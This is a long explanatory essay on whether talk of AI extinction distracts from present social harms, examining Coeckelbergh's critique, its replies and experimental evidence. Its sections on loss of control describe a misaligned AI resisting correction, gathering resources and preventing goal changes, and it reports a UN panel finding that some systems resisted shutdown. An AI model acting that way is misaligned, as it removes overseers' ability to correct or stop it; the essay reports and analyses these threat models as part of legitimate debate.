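# Does the End-of-the-World Framing of AI Distract from Its Social and Ethical Problems? Coeckelbergh's Critique and the Replies

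## What is meant by existential risk from AI?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of freedom from which humanity could never recover. Some AI researchers, philosophers and company executives believe that artificial intelligence poses such a risk. The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh complained in a 2014 essay that this idea gets too much attention, and many critics have made versions of his complaint since. They argue that talk about the end of the world draws attention from harms that AI systems already cause or soon will, such as biased decisions, surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated corporate power. Defenders reply that anyone who studies the dangers of a technology has to study the worst ones too.

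### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in. Extinction leaves no people, unrecoverable collapse leaves people but no civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia leaves a civilisation "locked into a terrible form".

Existential catastrophes differ from other disasters because they are permanent. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) explain the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between an event's scope (how many people it affects) and its severity (how badly it affects them). An existential catastrophe is extreme in both, since it ruins or prevents the lives of nearly all future generations. A large pandemic is a global catastrophe, but humanity would normally recover from it. Nuclear war could kill more people than any event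 in history, but experts think it is relatively unlikely to end the species.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that defining existential risk as the risk of extinction would leave out other outcomes that seem about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction would be enormously bad, and some who doubt it would still count a permanent world dictatorship as a catastrophe. One awkward result of the broad definition is that people living just after such a takeover could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because they could not be certain that the takeover was permanent.

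The public argument about AI is usually narrower. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that it mostly concerns extinction, and they adopted that meaning themselves. They also found that both critics and defenders use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. Some disagreements start with this loose usage. For example, saying that AI will not kill everyone answers the extinction claim but does not address the possibility of a permanent dictatorship.

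### Two routes to catastrophe

The first route is misuse or accident, which does not require an AI cleverer than people. Biological and chemical weapons are the main worry. Swoboda and colleagues write that AI could help to design pathogens that are deadlier or harder to treat than natural ones, and that chatbots could give people expert knowledge they would otherwise lack. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. The danger grows with the number of people who could attempt an attack, particularly as gene synthesis gets cheaper.

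The second route is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The usual argument involves a superintelligence, which is, to adapt Bostrom's definition, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The argument starts from the premise that it is hard to state exactly what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. If engineers give a powerful system a slightly wrong goal, the system is more likely to achieve it, whatever it is, by staying on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A system that acted on such reasoning would resist correction, and if it were also far better than people at planning and persuasion, they would probably fail to correct it. Some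 versions add an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which a machine better than people at designing machines builds a better one, which then does the same.

The argument assumes that high intelligence does not bring good values with it, which is known as the orthogonality thesis. It does not require the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. Some philosophers reject the orthogonality thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would also understand what is moral. Others doubt the intelligence explosion because each improvement might be harder to make than the last. Vold and Harris set out the whole argument in numbered premises and conclude only that people could build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence. Expert estimates of how likely they are to do so differ widely.

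Besides these two routes, Vold and Harris discuss structural risks, in which AI makes the world more dangerous without any system malfunctioning, for example by setting off an arms race. Other writers describe an accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms together weaken society until it collapses beyond recovery. "Loss of control" has no agreed definition. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, compared existing definitions and found that some include failures that occur in current systems, while others cover only very advanced or superintelligent AI. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already begun.

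### Objecting to a framing

A framing is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some of its features over others. It affects which questions people ask, whom they consult and which remedies they consider. For example, if every public meeting in a town below a dam is about whether the dam will burst, the town will hire engineers but may never discuss who owns the water or what happened to the farmers whose land the reservoir covered. A resident can object to this narrow focus and still believe that the dam is unsafe.

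Existential-risk framing presents AI chiefly as something that might end or permanently cripple humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026 text) raises a broader objection, which applies to risk in general. It argues that the ethics of AI should not be framed entirely in terms of risk, because some moral considerations have nothing to do with consequences, some of the bad effects are already happening, and ethics should offer a picture of a future worth wanting as well as a list of dangers. Yet the same entry calls technical safety work highly important and recommends that philosophers who reject the arguments for existential risk admit that they might be wrong.

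Many critics both object to the framing and doubt the risk. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and added that it takes the focus from things that matter now. Better evidence of danger would weaken her first objection but might not weaken the second.

### The fields involved

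Coeckelbergh works in philosophy of technology, the study of what technology is and how it shapes people, societies and values. For most of the field's history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, its practitioners studied what technology means for society and culture and took little interest in how engineers work. Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner belong to this tradition, whose members have mostly been critical of technology's effects. A second branch, which studies engineering practice, has developed since the 1960s. Coeckelbergh wrote a textbook on the older tradition. Someone with that background is likely to ask what kind of society is forming around a machine, and may regard the chance that it will kill everyone as a fairly small part of the subject.

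People who work on AI directly distinguish "AI ethics" from "AI safety". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes the difference as mostly one of emphasis. AI safety work concentrates on what happens once AI is capable enough to rival humanity for control, while AI ethics work concentrates on problems with today's systems, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use. Plenty of research on language models belongs to both. Writers used to call the two sets of concerns "long-term" and "near-term", but Häggström recommends dropping those terms because many leading experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

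Relations between the two groups are poor. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who moved into safety research in 2022, had assumed the two labels meant the same thing until he discovered that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thought this was overstated. He attributed the conflict mainly to real or perceived competition for attention and resources, and found that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He acknowledges that his own contributions are mostly on the safety side.

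### From 2014 to 2026

The fear is much older than the research. Vold and Harris trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected them eventually to "take control". The modern debate took shape in 2014. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which discusses how such a machine might arise and why people might fail to control it. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in an interview that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about an upgrade to the software that helped him communicate, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently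 long time".

Two documents brought the subject to a mass audience in the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and it has more than 31,000 signatures. The letter raises social concerns, such as propaganda and the automation of jobs, alongside the existential concern of "loss of control of our civilization". The measures it proposes include watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm that AI causes. Its citations on the risks of AI include a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the preoccupation with existential risk.

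The second document is a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published it on 30 May and announced it in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not mention present harms, though the press release says that addressing them is crucial. Most people who heard about the statement presumably heard only the sentence. Häggström notes that a surge of complaints about distraction followed the two documents.

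By late 2026 governments were taking an interest in existential risk. More than 100 independent experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, guided the year's International AI Safety Report, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The report covers loss of control alongside more ordinary failures such as fabricated information and bad medical advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Governments do not always accept warnings of such risks, however. When AI researchers backed a former Anthropic employee's warning of extinction in September 2026, the Pentagon rejected the warning, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

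### What "it is a distraction" can mean

The warnings continue to draw complaints. In the same month, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. This is the distraction argument, which holds that existential-risk framing is objectionable because it takes attention or resources from present harms.

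Swoboda and colleagues tried to write the argument out in steps. Their version starts from four supposed effects of existential-risk talk. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves, it helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If the talk has these effects, the argument continues, then it distracts from the harms that AI causes today. Even this tidy version contains claims of more than one kind, and critics often make others along with them. At least four need separate answers:

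- Existential-risk framing causes people or governments to care less, or do less, about present harms. This is a claim about causes. The part of it that researchers can test, by exposing people to the framing and measuring their concern or action, is the distraction hypothesis.
- Present harms should come first, because they are certain and people are suffering from them now. This is a claim about urgency. It could be right even if the framing had never diverted anyone's attention.
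- Companies and politicians promote the framing because it suits them. This is a claim about interests. A warning can be convenient for the person who gives it and still be true.
- A catastrophe with a probability attached is the wrong model of what AI puts at stake, because technology also changes how people live and what they value. This is a claim about what risk is, and no measurement of public attention could settle it.

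## What did Coeckelbergh argue in 2014?

Hawking explained his fear to the BBC in December 2014. A machine that could match or surpass people "would take off on its own", he said, and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Coeckelbergh answered him the same month in WIRED with an essay titled "Sure, Artificial Intelligence May End Our World, But That Is Not the Main Problem", which he announced on his website (Coeckelbergh, 2014, *Article about artificial intelligence in WIRED*).

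Coeckelbergh, a Belgian born in 1975, studied social and political sciences before he turned to philosophy. In 2014 he was a professor at De Montfort University in Leicester. He has taught philosophy of media and technology at the University of Vienna since 2015 and has advised the European Commission and the Belgian government on AI, according to the biography published with *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* (Hulstaert, 2026), an interview in the Belgian magazine Knack.

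### What he concedes

The concession in the first half of the title is sincere. Coeckelbergh does not claim that scenarios in which AI ends the world are necessarily false, and he thinks that reflecting on science fiction may even be "mandatory". In *AI Ethics for Real Scenarios Leave Sci Fi for the Movies*, a later Social Trends Institute interview about his 2020 book *AI Ethics*, he called science fiction "a great starting point" for philosophers who want to think about AI and the future of humanity. In *¿Qué tipo de cíborgs queremos ser?*, a published conversation with a political scientist (Criado and Coeckelbergh, 2023), he discussed the two Blade Runner films, which he thought helpful for the same purpose.

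Unlike Melanie Mitchell, then, Coeckelbergh does not rest his objection on doubts about the risk. But his concession that the scenario is "not necessarily false" is vague, because it fits a chance of one in a million as well as one in two. The second half of the title is easy to accept if the chance is one in a million but very hard to accept if it is one in two, because few problems could be as serious as an even chance that everyone will die. So although Coeckelbergh does not argue about probabilities, his ranking of the problems depends on them.

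Coeckelbergh objects to an exclusive focus on these scenarios because, he argues, it makes people lose sight of more urgent ethical and social questions. He applies the same complaint to utopias, since someone who expects a superintelligence to cure every disease and abolish poverty is also overlooking the technology that people use today. His objection is therefore to the scenarios' distance from present life. In the conversation with Criado, he said that he had written *AI Ethics* partly against transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and against people who expect superintelligence to define AI's future.

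### The neglected questions

Coeckelbergh lists privacy, stress at work, the power of large technology companies over democracy, the loss of jobs, new financial technologies, capitalism and the environment. Few of these are questions about AI in a narrow sense, since most would arise in a world with computers, phones and the internet but no intelligent machines.

Coeckelbergh explained these concerns in later interviews. On stress, he told Hulstaert that e-mail once looked like a liberation but now puts many people under constant pressure. When a tool lets people work faster, others expect more work from them, and he thinks AI may have the same effect. On corporate power, he pointed to a video in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined private companies supplying AI through a kind of meter, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh objected that Altman can make sweeping pronouncements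 about the future of society, and also build that future, without any democratic check.

His worry about jobs goes beyond lost income. If machines did most of the work, people would have to find meaning elsewhere, and he told Criado that he could imagine them turning to social, creative or environmental work. He fears a hierarchy in which some people live at leisure and others do not. He thinks even the leisured would be tragic figures, because machines cannot give them the recognition that people get from one another, and they would be left with mindless consumption. The environmental question also has a social side. In the Social Trends Institute interview, he said that data centres and some kinds of machine learning use a lot of energy, and that people who live where floods are common will suffer more from climate change than others.

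Coeckelbergh says that the questions on his list concern what lives we want to lead and what society we want to live in, which explains why he groups such different things together. He may mean that these problems are large. In that case, someone has to compare them with an existential catastrophe, and it is not obvious that they are larger. Or he may mean that they are a different kind of problem, because even a society that prevented every disaster would still have to decide what it wants its technology for.

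Hawking's scenario leaves little room for choice, since the machine takes off and overtakes people. Coeckelbergh rejects that picture of technology. He told Hulstaert that technology results from human choices and is not a force of nature, and that people can still change its course. But many who warn about extinction would agree with him, since they give warnings because they think people can still choose differently.

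### The argument in numbered steps

A magazine essay does not set out its logic formally, but the argument can take this form:

1. Scenarios in which AI ends or perfects the world may come true, and reflecting on them is worthwhile.
2. An exclusive focus on these scenarios leads people to neglect questions about privacy, work, corporate power, the economy and the environment.
3. The neglected questions are urgent, and they concern what lives and what society we want.
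4. People should not neglect questions of that kind.
5. Therefore people should not focus exclusively on the scenarios.
6. Therefore the best minds should give most of their energy to the other questions.

Step 5 follows from the earlier steps, and hardly anyone would reject it. Step 6, the advice Coeckelbergh ends with, does not follow from step 5.

Step 5 rules out only an exclusive focus on end-of-the-world scenarios, while step 6 requires researchers to spend less than half their effort on them. A community that spent 70 per cent of its effort on the scenarios and 30 per cent on the questions in Coeckelbergh's list would satisfy step 5 but violate step 6. Nothing in the first five steps shows that such a community has made a mistake.

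It is also doubtful that anyone focused exclusively on end-of-the-world scenarios. The BBC article on Hawking's remarks mentioned the fear that clever machines would swiftly destroy millions of jobs. It also reported Hawking's own view that internet companies should help to counter terrorism without sacrificing freedom and privacy. Two items on Coeckelbergh's list therefore appeared in the news story about the warning he was answering. They took up only a few sentences under a headline about the end of mankind, which somewhat supports the weaker complaint that the scenarios get too much of the attention.

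Coeckelbergh later made that weaker complaint himself. In the Social Trends Institute interview he said that far-future scenarios "often" dominate the discussion of AI ethics and "distract from present and urgent ethical issues". This supports his conclusion better, because if the scenarios take up more than half of the discussion, advising people to give most of their energy to other things is at least advice to change something. But he would need to specify which discussion he means and give evidence of how much of it the scenarios fill, since the share might differ between newspapers, philosophy departments and parliaments. Even if the scenarios do dominate, his conclusion still needs an argument that they should not.

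### Closing the gap

Two further claims would carry the argument from step 5 to step 6. One is about urgency and the other is about scarcity.

The urgency claim is that good thinking about the neglected questions does more good than good thinking about the scenarios. Coeckelbergh calls the neglected questions more urgent, so he accepts something like this. But urgency ordinarily concerns what to do first, and step 6 is about how much to do. For example, a family with a leaking roof and slowly failing foundations should call the roofer today, but they may still be right to spend most of their money on the foundations.

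To support the word "most", Coeckelbergh needs a stronger claim about urgency. Extra effort usually achieves less as more people work on a problem, because the easy and important tasks get done first. Effort is best divided when another hour would do equal good on either side. For most of the effort to belong on the neglected questions, he needs it to be true that another hour on them would still do more good than an hour on the scenarios, even after those questions had received half of everyone's effort. This might well be true, given how many questions he lists and how many people they affect. It depends partly on the probability of catastrophe, which he leaves open, and partly on whether research done now could reduce that probability.

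The scarcity claim is that attention is limited, so any attention the scenarios gain is taken from the other questions. Without this claim, someone could accept that the neglected questions are more urgent and still ask for more work on both them and the scenarios. Coeckelbergh reasoned similarly about money when he criticised technology billionaires' plans to settle in space. He told the Social Trends Institute that these were huge investments in technologies that do little to solve problems on earth. He assumed that the money would otherwise do more good here, which is likely only if the billionaires would have spent it on those problems.

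The claim that attention is scarce is most plausible for a single person or institution. A philosopher who spends a year writing about superintelligence cannot spend that year writing about surveillance, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. The claim is less obvious for a whole society, because a warning about extinction might attract readers, donors and researchers who would otherwise have ignored AI, and some of them might become interested in privacy or jobs. The essay's reasoning cannot settle whether this happens, which would have to be tested with experiments and surveys.

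The "best minds" have different talents, which complicates Coeckelbergh's advice. Someone good at the mathematics of machine learning may be well suited to studying how to keep an AI system under control but have nothing useful to offer on labour law. Moving that person to the problems on Coeckelbergh's list could set back the first field more than it helped the second. His advice makes more sense for people who could work on either subject, as many philosophers probably could.

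With both claims included, the argument is a serious one. Its premises are that attention is limited, that it does more good when given to the neglected questions, and that this would remain true until those questions received most of it. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then say which premise is false.

### What he has said since

Coeckelbergh has returned to the subject many times, keeping his main complaint but changing some of the points around it. In the Social Trends Institute interview, he added bias and responsibility for what machines do to his list of concerns. His examples were a person who goes to prison and a person who cannot get a loan, each after a machine's recommendation. He argued that somebody owes these people an explanation and that such cases already occur in the United States.

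Extinction did not come up in El País' interview with Coeckelbergh, *La combinación de democracias débiles, capitalismo e IA es peligrosa* (2023), which appeared on 26 May, between the open letter and the statement on extinction. The interviewer asked whether AI threatened democracy and work. Coeckelbergh said that the mixture of weak democracies, capitalism and AI was dangerous, that technology companies were gaining more and more power, and that a few people profited while everyone else was "milked" for data. Nearly all of these points would fit in his 2014 list.

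He was more direct in UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, an interview with the UN's information centre for Western Europe after his appointment to a UN scientific panel on AI in 2026. The interviewer mentioned several threats, including AI getting out of control, and asked which was the biggest. Coeckelbergh said he had concentrated on political risks but also saw a big psychological risk from addiction and dependency. He said the danger was "not so much about AI becoming conscious or taking over" as about concrete risks to education and to vulnerable people, such as children and the very lonely, who may take a chatbot for a person. In the 2014 essay he left open whether the scenarios would come true. Here he goes a little further and ranks takeover below other risks, although he gives no reason. He also groups consciousness with takeover, although the usual argument about loss of control does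 not require a conscious machine.

Coeckelbergh's recent work also considers who benefits from end-of-the-world scenarios, whereas in 2014 he criticised them for what they made people overlook. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, contrast "strong" narratives about AI, such as those about extinction, with "weak" ones about policy and everyday use. They argue that people mobilise the strong narratives "to eclipse every other alternative" at a time when the world is already on edge, and that the AI industry builds its power on such stories. Supporting this claim requires evidence of what companies gain from the stories, while the earlier claim about distraction requires evidence of how they affect their audience. Religion also has a larger place in his recent work, above all in Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*.

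Coeckelbergh now sits on a UN panel that has issued warnings like those he thinks people overrate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists him among its members. Announcing the report in July, the United Nations (2026) said that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel also found that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. A report by 40 people is poor evidence of what any one of them thinks about a particular finding. Still, it is harder in 2026 than it was in 2014 to treat loss of control as mainly science fiction.

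Coeckelbergh also told Hulstaert that he had internally criticised the panel's mandate for excluding military uses of AI, because anyone who leaves them out misses part of the picture. A defender of research on catastrophe could make the same argument about leaving out the worst outcomes.

In the same interview, Hulstaert asked why so few people seem worried about AI. Coeckelbergh replied that the greatest risks are abstract at first, as climate change was for years when it existed mainly in models and predictions. The deeper threats to democracy may look distant, he said, but they are approaching faster than we think. People who warn about extinction reason in much the same way when they ask the public to act before the evidence is plain to everyone. Coeckelbergh can consistently accept this reasoning for democracy and still give extinction a lower priority, but he needs a reason other than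 its distance.

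## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Coeckelbergh assumed in 2014 that end-of-the-world scenarios make people lose sight of other problems, but he offered no evidence. After the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, other critics made the same claim as an accusation. Whether they are right depends on how readers, journalists and governments respond to warnings, and researchers have since measured some of these responses.

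### The accusation

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war with AI-powered weapons more likely. It also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk. The editorial ended by calling "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosopher Huw Price, who quotes this ending in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Calling only present risks "actual" also implies that extinction is not a real risk, which is the point in dispute.

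Jecker, Atuire and colleagues made the accusation at greater length in *AI and the falling sky* (Journal of Medical Ethics, 2024). They begin with a Buddhist tale about a hare who mistakes a falling fruit for the end of the world and starts a stampede, which a lion stops before the animals run into the sea. They argue that extinction makes headlines, so people repeat the warnings and give them too much weight, and immediate threats lose attention. They quote Coeckelbergh's complaint about limiting AI ethics to "dreams and nightmares about the distant future".

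Their list of neglected subjects includes other threats to human survival, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant microbes, and the benefits of AI, which has helped researchers find two new antibiotics. The rest are harms that AI already causes. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had invented. In Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lack internet access, the average household generates no digital data and so is missing from the datasets that developers use.

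These are serious problems, but listing them does not show that people have stopped noticing them. The article's nearest thing to a measurement, a 2023 Nature survey of 1,600 scientists about the rise of AI in science, suggests that they have not. In the survey, 69 per cent worried that AI tools would encourage reliance on pattern recognition without understanding, 58 per cent that results could entrench bias, and 55 per cent that fraud would become easier. Most of the scientists still worried about ordinary problems, whatever they had heard about extinction that year. Jecker and colleagues end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, which few defenders would refuse.

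Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, direct the accusation at governments. They argue that the UK's AI Safety Summit of 2023 and the G7's Hiroshima process, a series of talks among rich democracies about governing AI, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes, leaving what they call a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. To fill it, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories. They describe this research as plentiful, so their claim is that the people setting the agenda ignored it, not that talk of extinction had driven it out of universities. They give reasons to think the agenda was narrow, but do not try to establish what would have been on it if nobody had warned about extinction.

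### From four effects to distraction

Swoboda and colleagues published a formal version of the argument in the journal Ethics and Information Technology in March 2026. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, on investment, executives' influence, companies' framing of public debate, and legislation. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

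Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, according to the 2024 AI Index. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and Swoboda and colleagues think its success explains both the investment and the alarm. This is more plausible than the idea that warnings of catastrophe attracted the investment. Some investors may have taken the warnings as a sign of how powerful AI would become, but nobody has shown that they did, or that the extra money was drawn away from work on present harms.

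The claim about legislation fits the record of 2023 and 2024 poorly. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive. These examples refute the claim that politicians thought only about future AI. But they don't show that politicians did as much about present harms as they otherwise would have. Biden's order, for example, might have covered bias better if its drafters had not also been thinking about extinction.

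The two remaining effects concern technology companies. Whether companies gain from the framing is a separate question from whether anyone else forgets about present harms.

Like Coeckelbergh's advice, the second premise depends on the assumption that present harms lose whatever attention existential risk gains. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that concern about a very large risk may lead people to consider many smaller ones that could contribute to it. The assumption can also fail when attention is limited. A newspaper has a limited number of pages, but a story about extinction might replace one about football or pensions, in which case AI's present harms would lose no coverage.

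Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against loss of control. They conclude that the evidence for distraction is weak, but they don't claim that it never happens.

The conclusion could still be true even if their version of the argument were refuted. Talk of extinction could distract people without any of the four effects, because journalists and officials found it more interesting than loan decisions. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check the choice of examples, though it does not make the reasoning worse. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues treat the UK summit's emphasis on existential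 risk as the problem, while the paper treats it as natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with different participants in each. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, with samples balanced for gender and political ideology.

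Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in quality or political slant.

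Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability to cause each outcome on a scale from 1 to 5. They were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem, and the researchers later suspected that this wording mixed up probability with seriousness. So in Study 2 the researchers asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened, both on ten-point scales. Study 3 used all three measures, with capability rated on both a five-point and a ten-point scale.

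The existential-risk headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis is right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table gives the changes Hoes and Gilardi found in ratings of those harms.

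| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they published them before collecting the data. Anyone who tests that many will get some low P values by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi also calculated values adjusted for the number of tests.

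Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the one in Study 1 is statistically significant after adjustment. The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted P value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but the result still matters because it is practically as strong as one with a P value of 0.049.

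The drop also fits one sensible version of the distraction argument. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might still believe that biased hiring software is common, or even think it more likely than before, but consider it less serious by comparison. This matches Study 2, where ratings of likelihood rose and ratings of impact fell.

Study 3 did not replicate the fall found in Study 2. Rated impact rose slightly, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The fall in Study 2 lies well outside that range. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement in each category, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not have detected an effect confined to Britain. Chance is a more likely explanation,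 given how many outcomes the researchers tested, but another experiment in Britain would be worth running.

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. To show that, researchers decide how small a change would be too small to matter, then check that the whole range of plausible effects is smaller than that. Hoes and Gilardi instead base their conclusion on the absence of a consistent drop, but their figures allow a rough version of the stricter test. For all three ten-point ratings in Study 3, the implied intervals exclude a fall of more than about a fifth of a point. Most people would probably consider a fall that small negligible, at least for a single reading.

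The title of the paper is therefore a little stronger than its results, which the text describes as "mixed effects on immediate harms". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further than the paper. It calls the finding "rather definitive" and concludes that existential-risk headlines clearly increase concern about immediate harms. Study 1 supports this conclusion, but the larger replication does not.

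Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely and more within AI's capabilities, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Few people can think that misinformation would be as bad as human extinction, so participants may have been thinking of milder catastrophes, or using the top of the scale for anything they considered very bad. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh the two kinds of risk if they had to choose.

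That matters because the distraction argument is about choosing between risks. A participant can give every risk a high rating, but a regulator has to divide a limited budget among them. Studies 1 and 2 included some measures closer to a real choice, such as ranking risks and signing a petition for responsible AI development, but the article tests the distraction hypothesis with the ratings.

The experiments also added little to what participants had already heard about AI. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of extinction warnings, so the experiments compared people who had read many such stories with people who had read five more. If years of coverage had slowly changed what everyone considered important, both groups would have changed together and the experiments could not have detected it. Participants recruited through a research website may also respond differently from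 other people, and few of them decide what a parliament or newspaper discusses.

### Newspapers, laws and summits

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who once accepted the distraction argument, distinguishes the effect of catastrophe talk on individual opinion from its effect on the coalitions that lobby governments. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reproduces a comment in which he welcomed the experiments and admitted that he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He also thinks that events have not borne out the worry about coalitions, because people working on AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order, despite being generally unwilling to work together. His change of mind is a reason to consider his view, but his claim about coalitions is a political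 judgement rather than a measured result.

Grunewald made the first attempt to measure the effect on institutions, in a 2023 analysis that is the main empirical source for Swoboda and colleagues. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety side. Google searches for prominent AI ethicists and their organisations were generally at least as common after the warnings of spring 2023 as before, and several of the ethicists gained Twitter followers faster. Grants also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to the institute that Timnit Gebru had founded. However, three of the four sessions on risk at the UK summit covered subjects related to existential risk.

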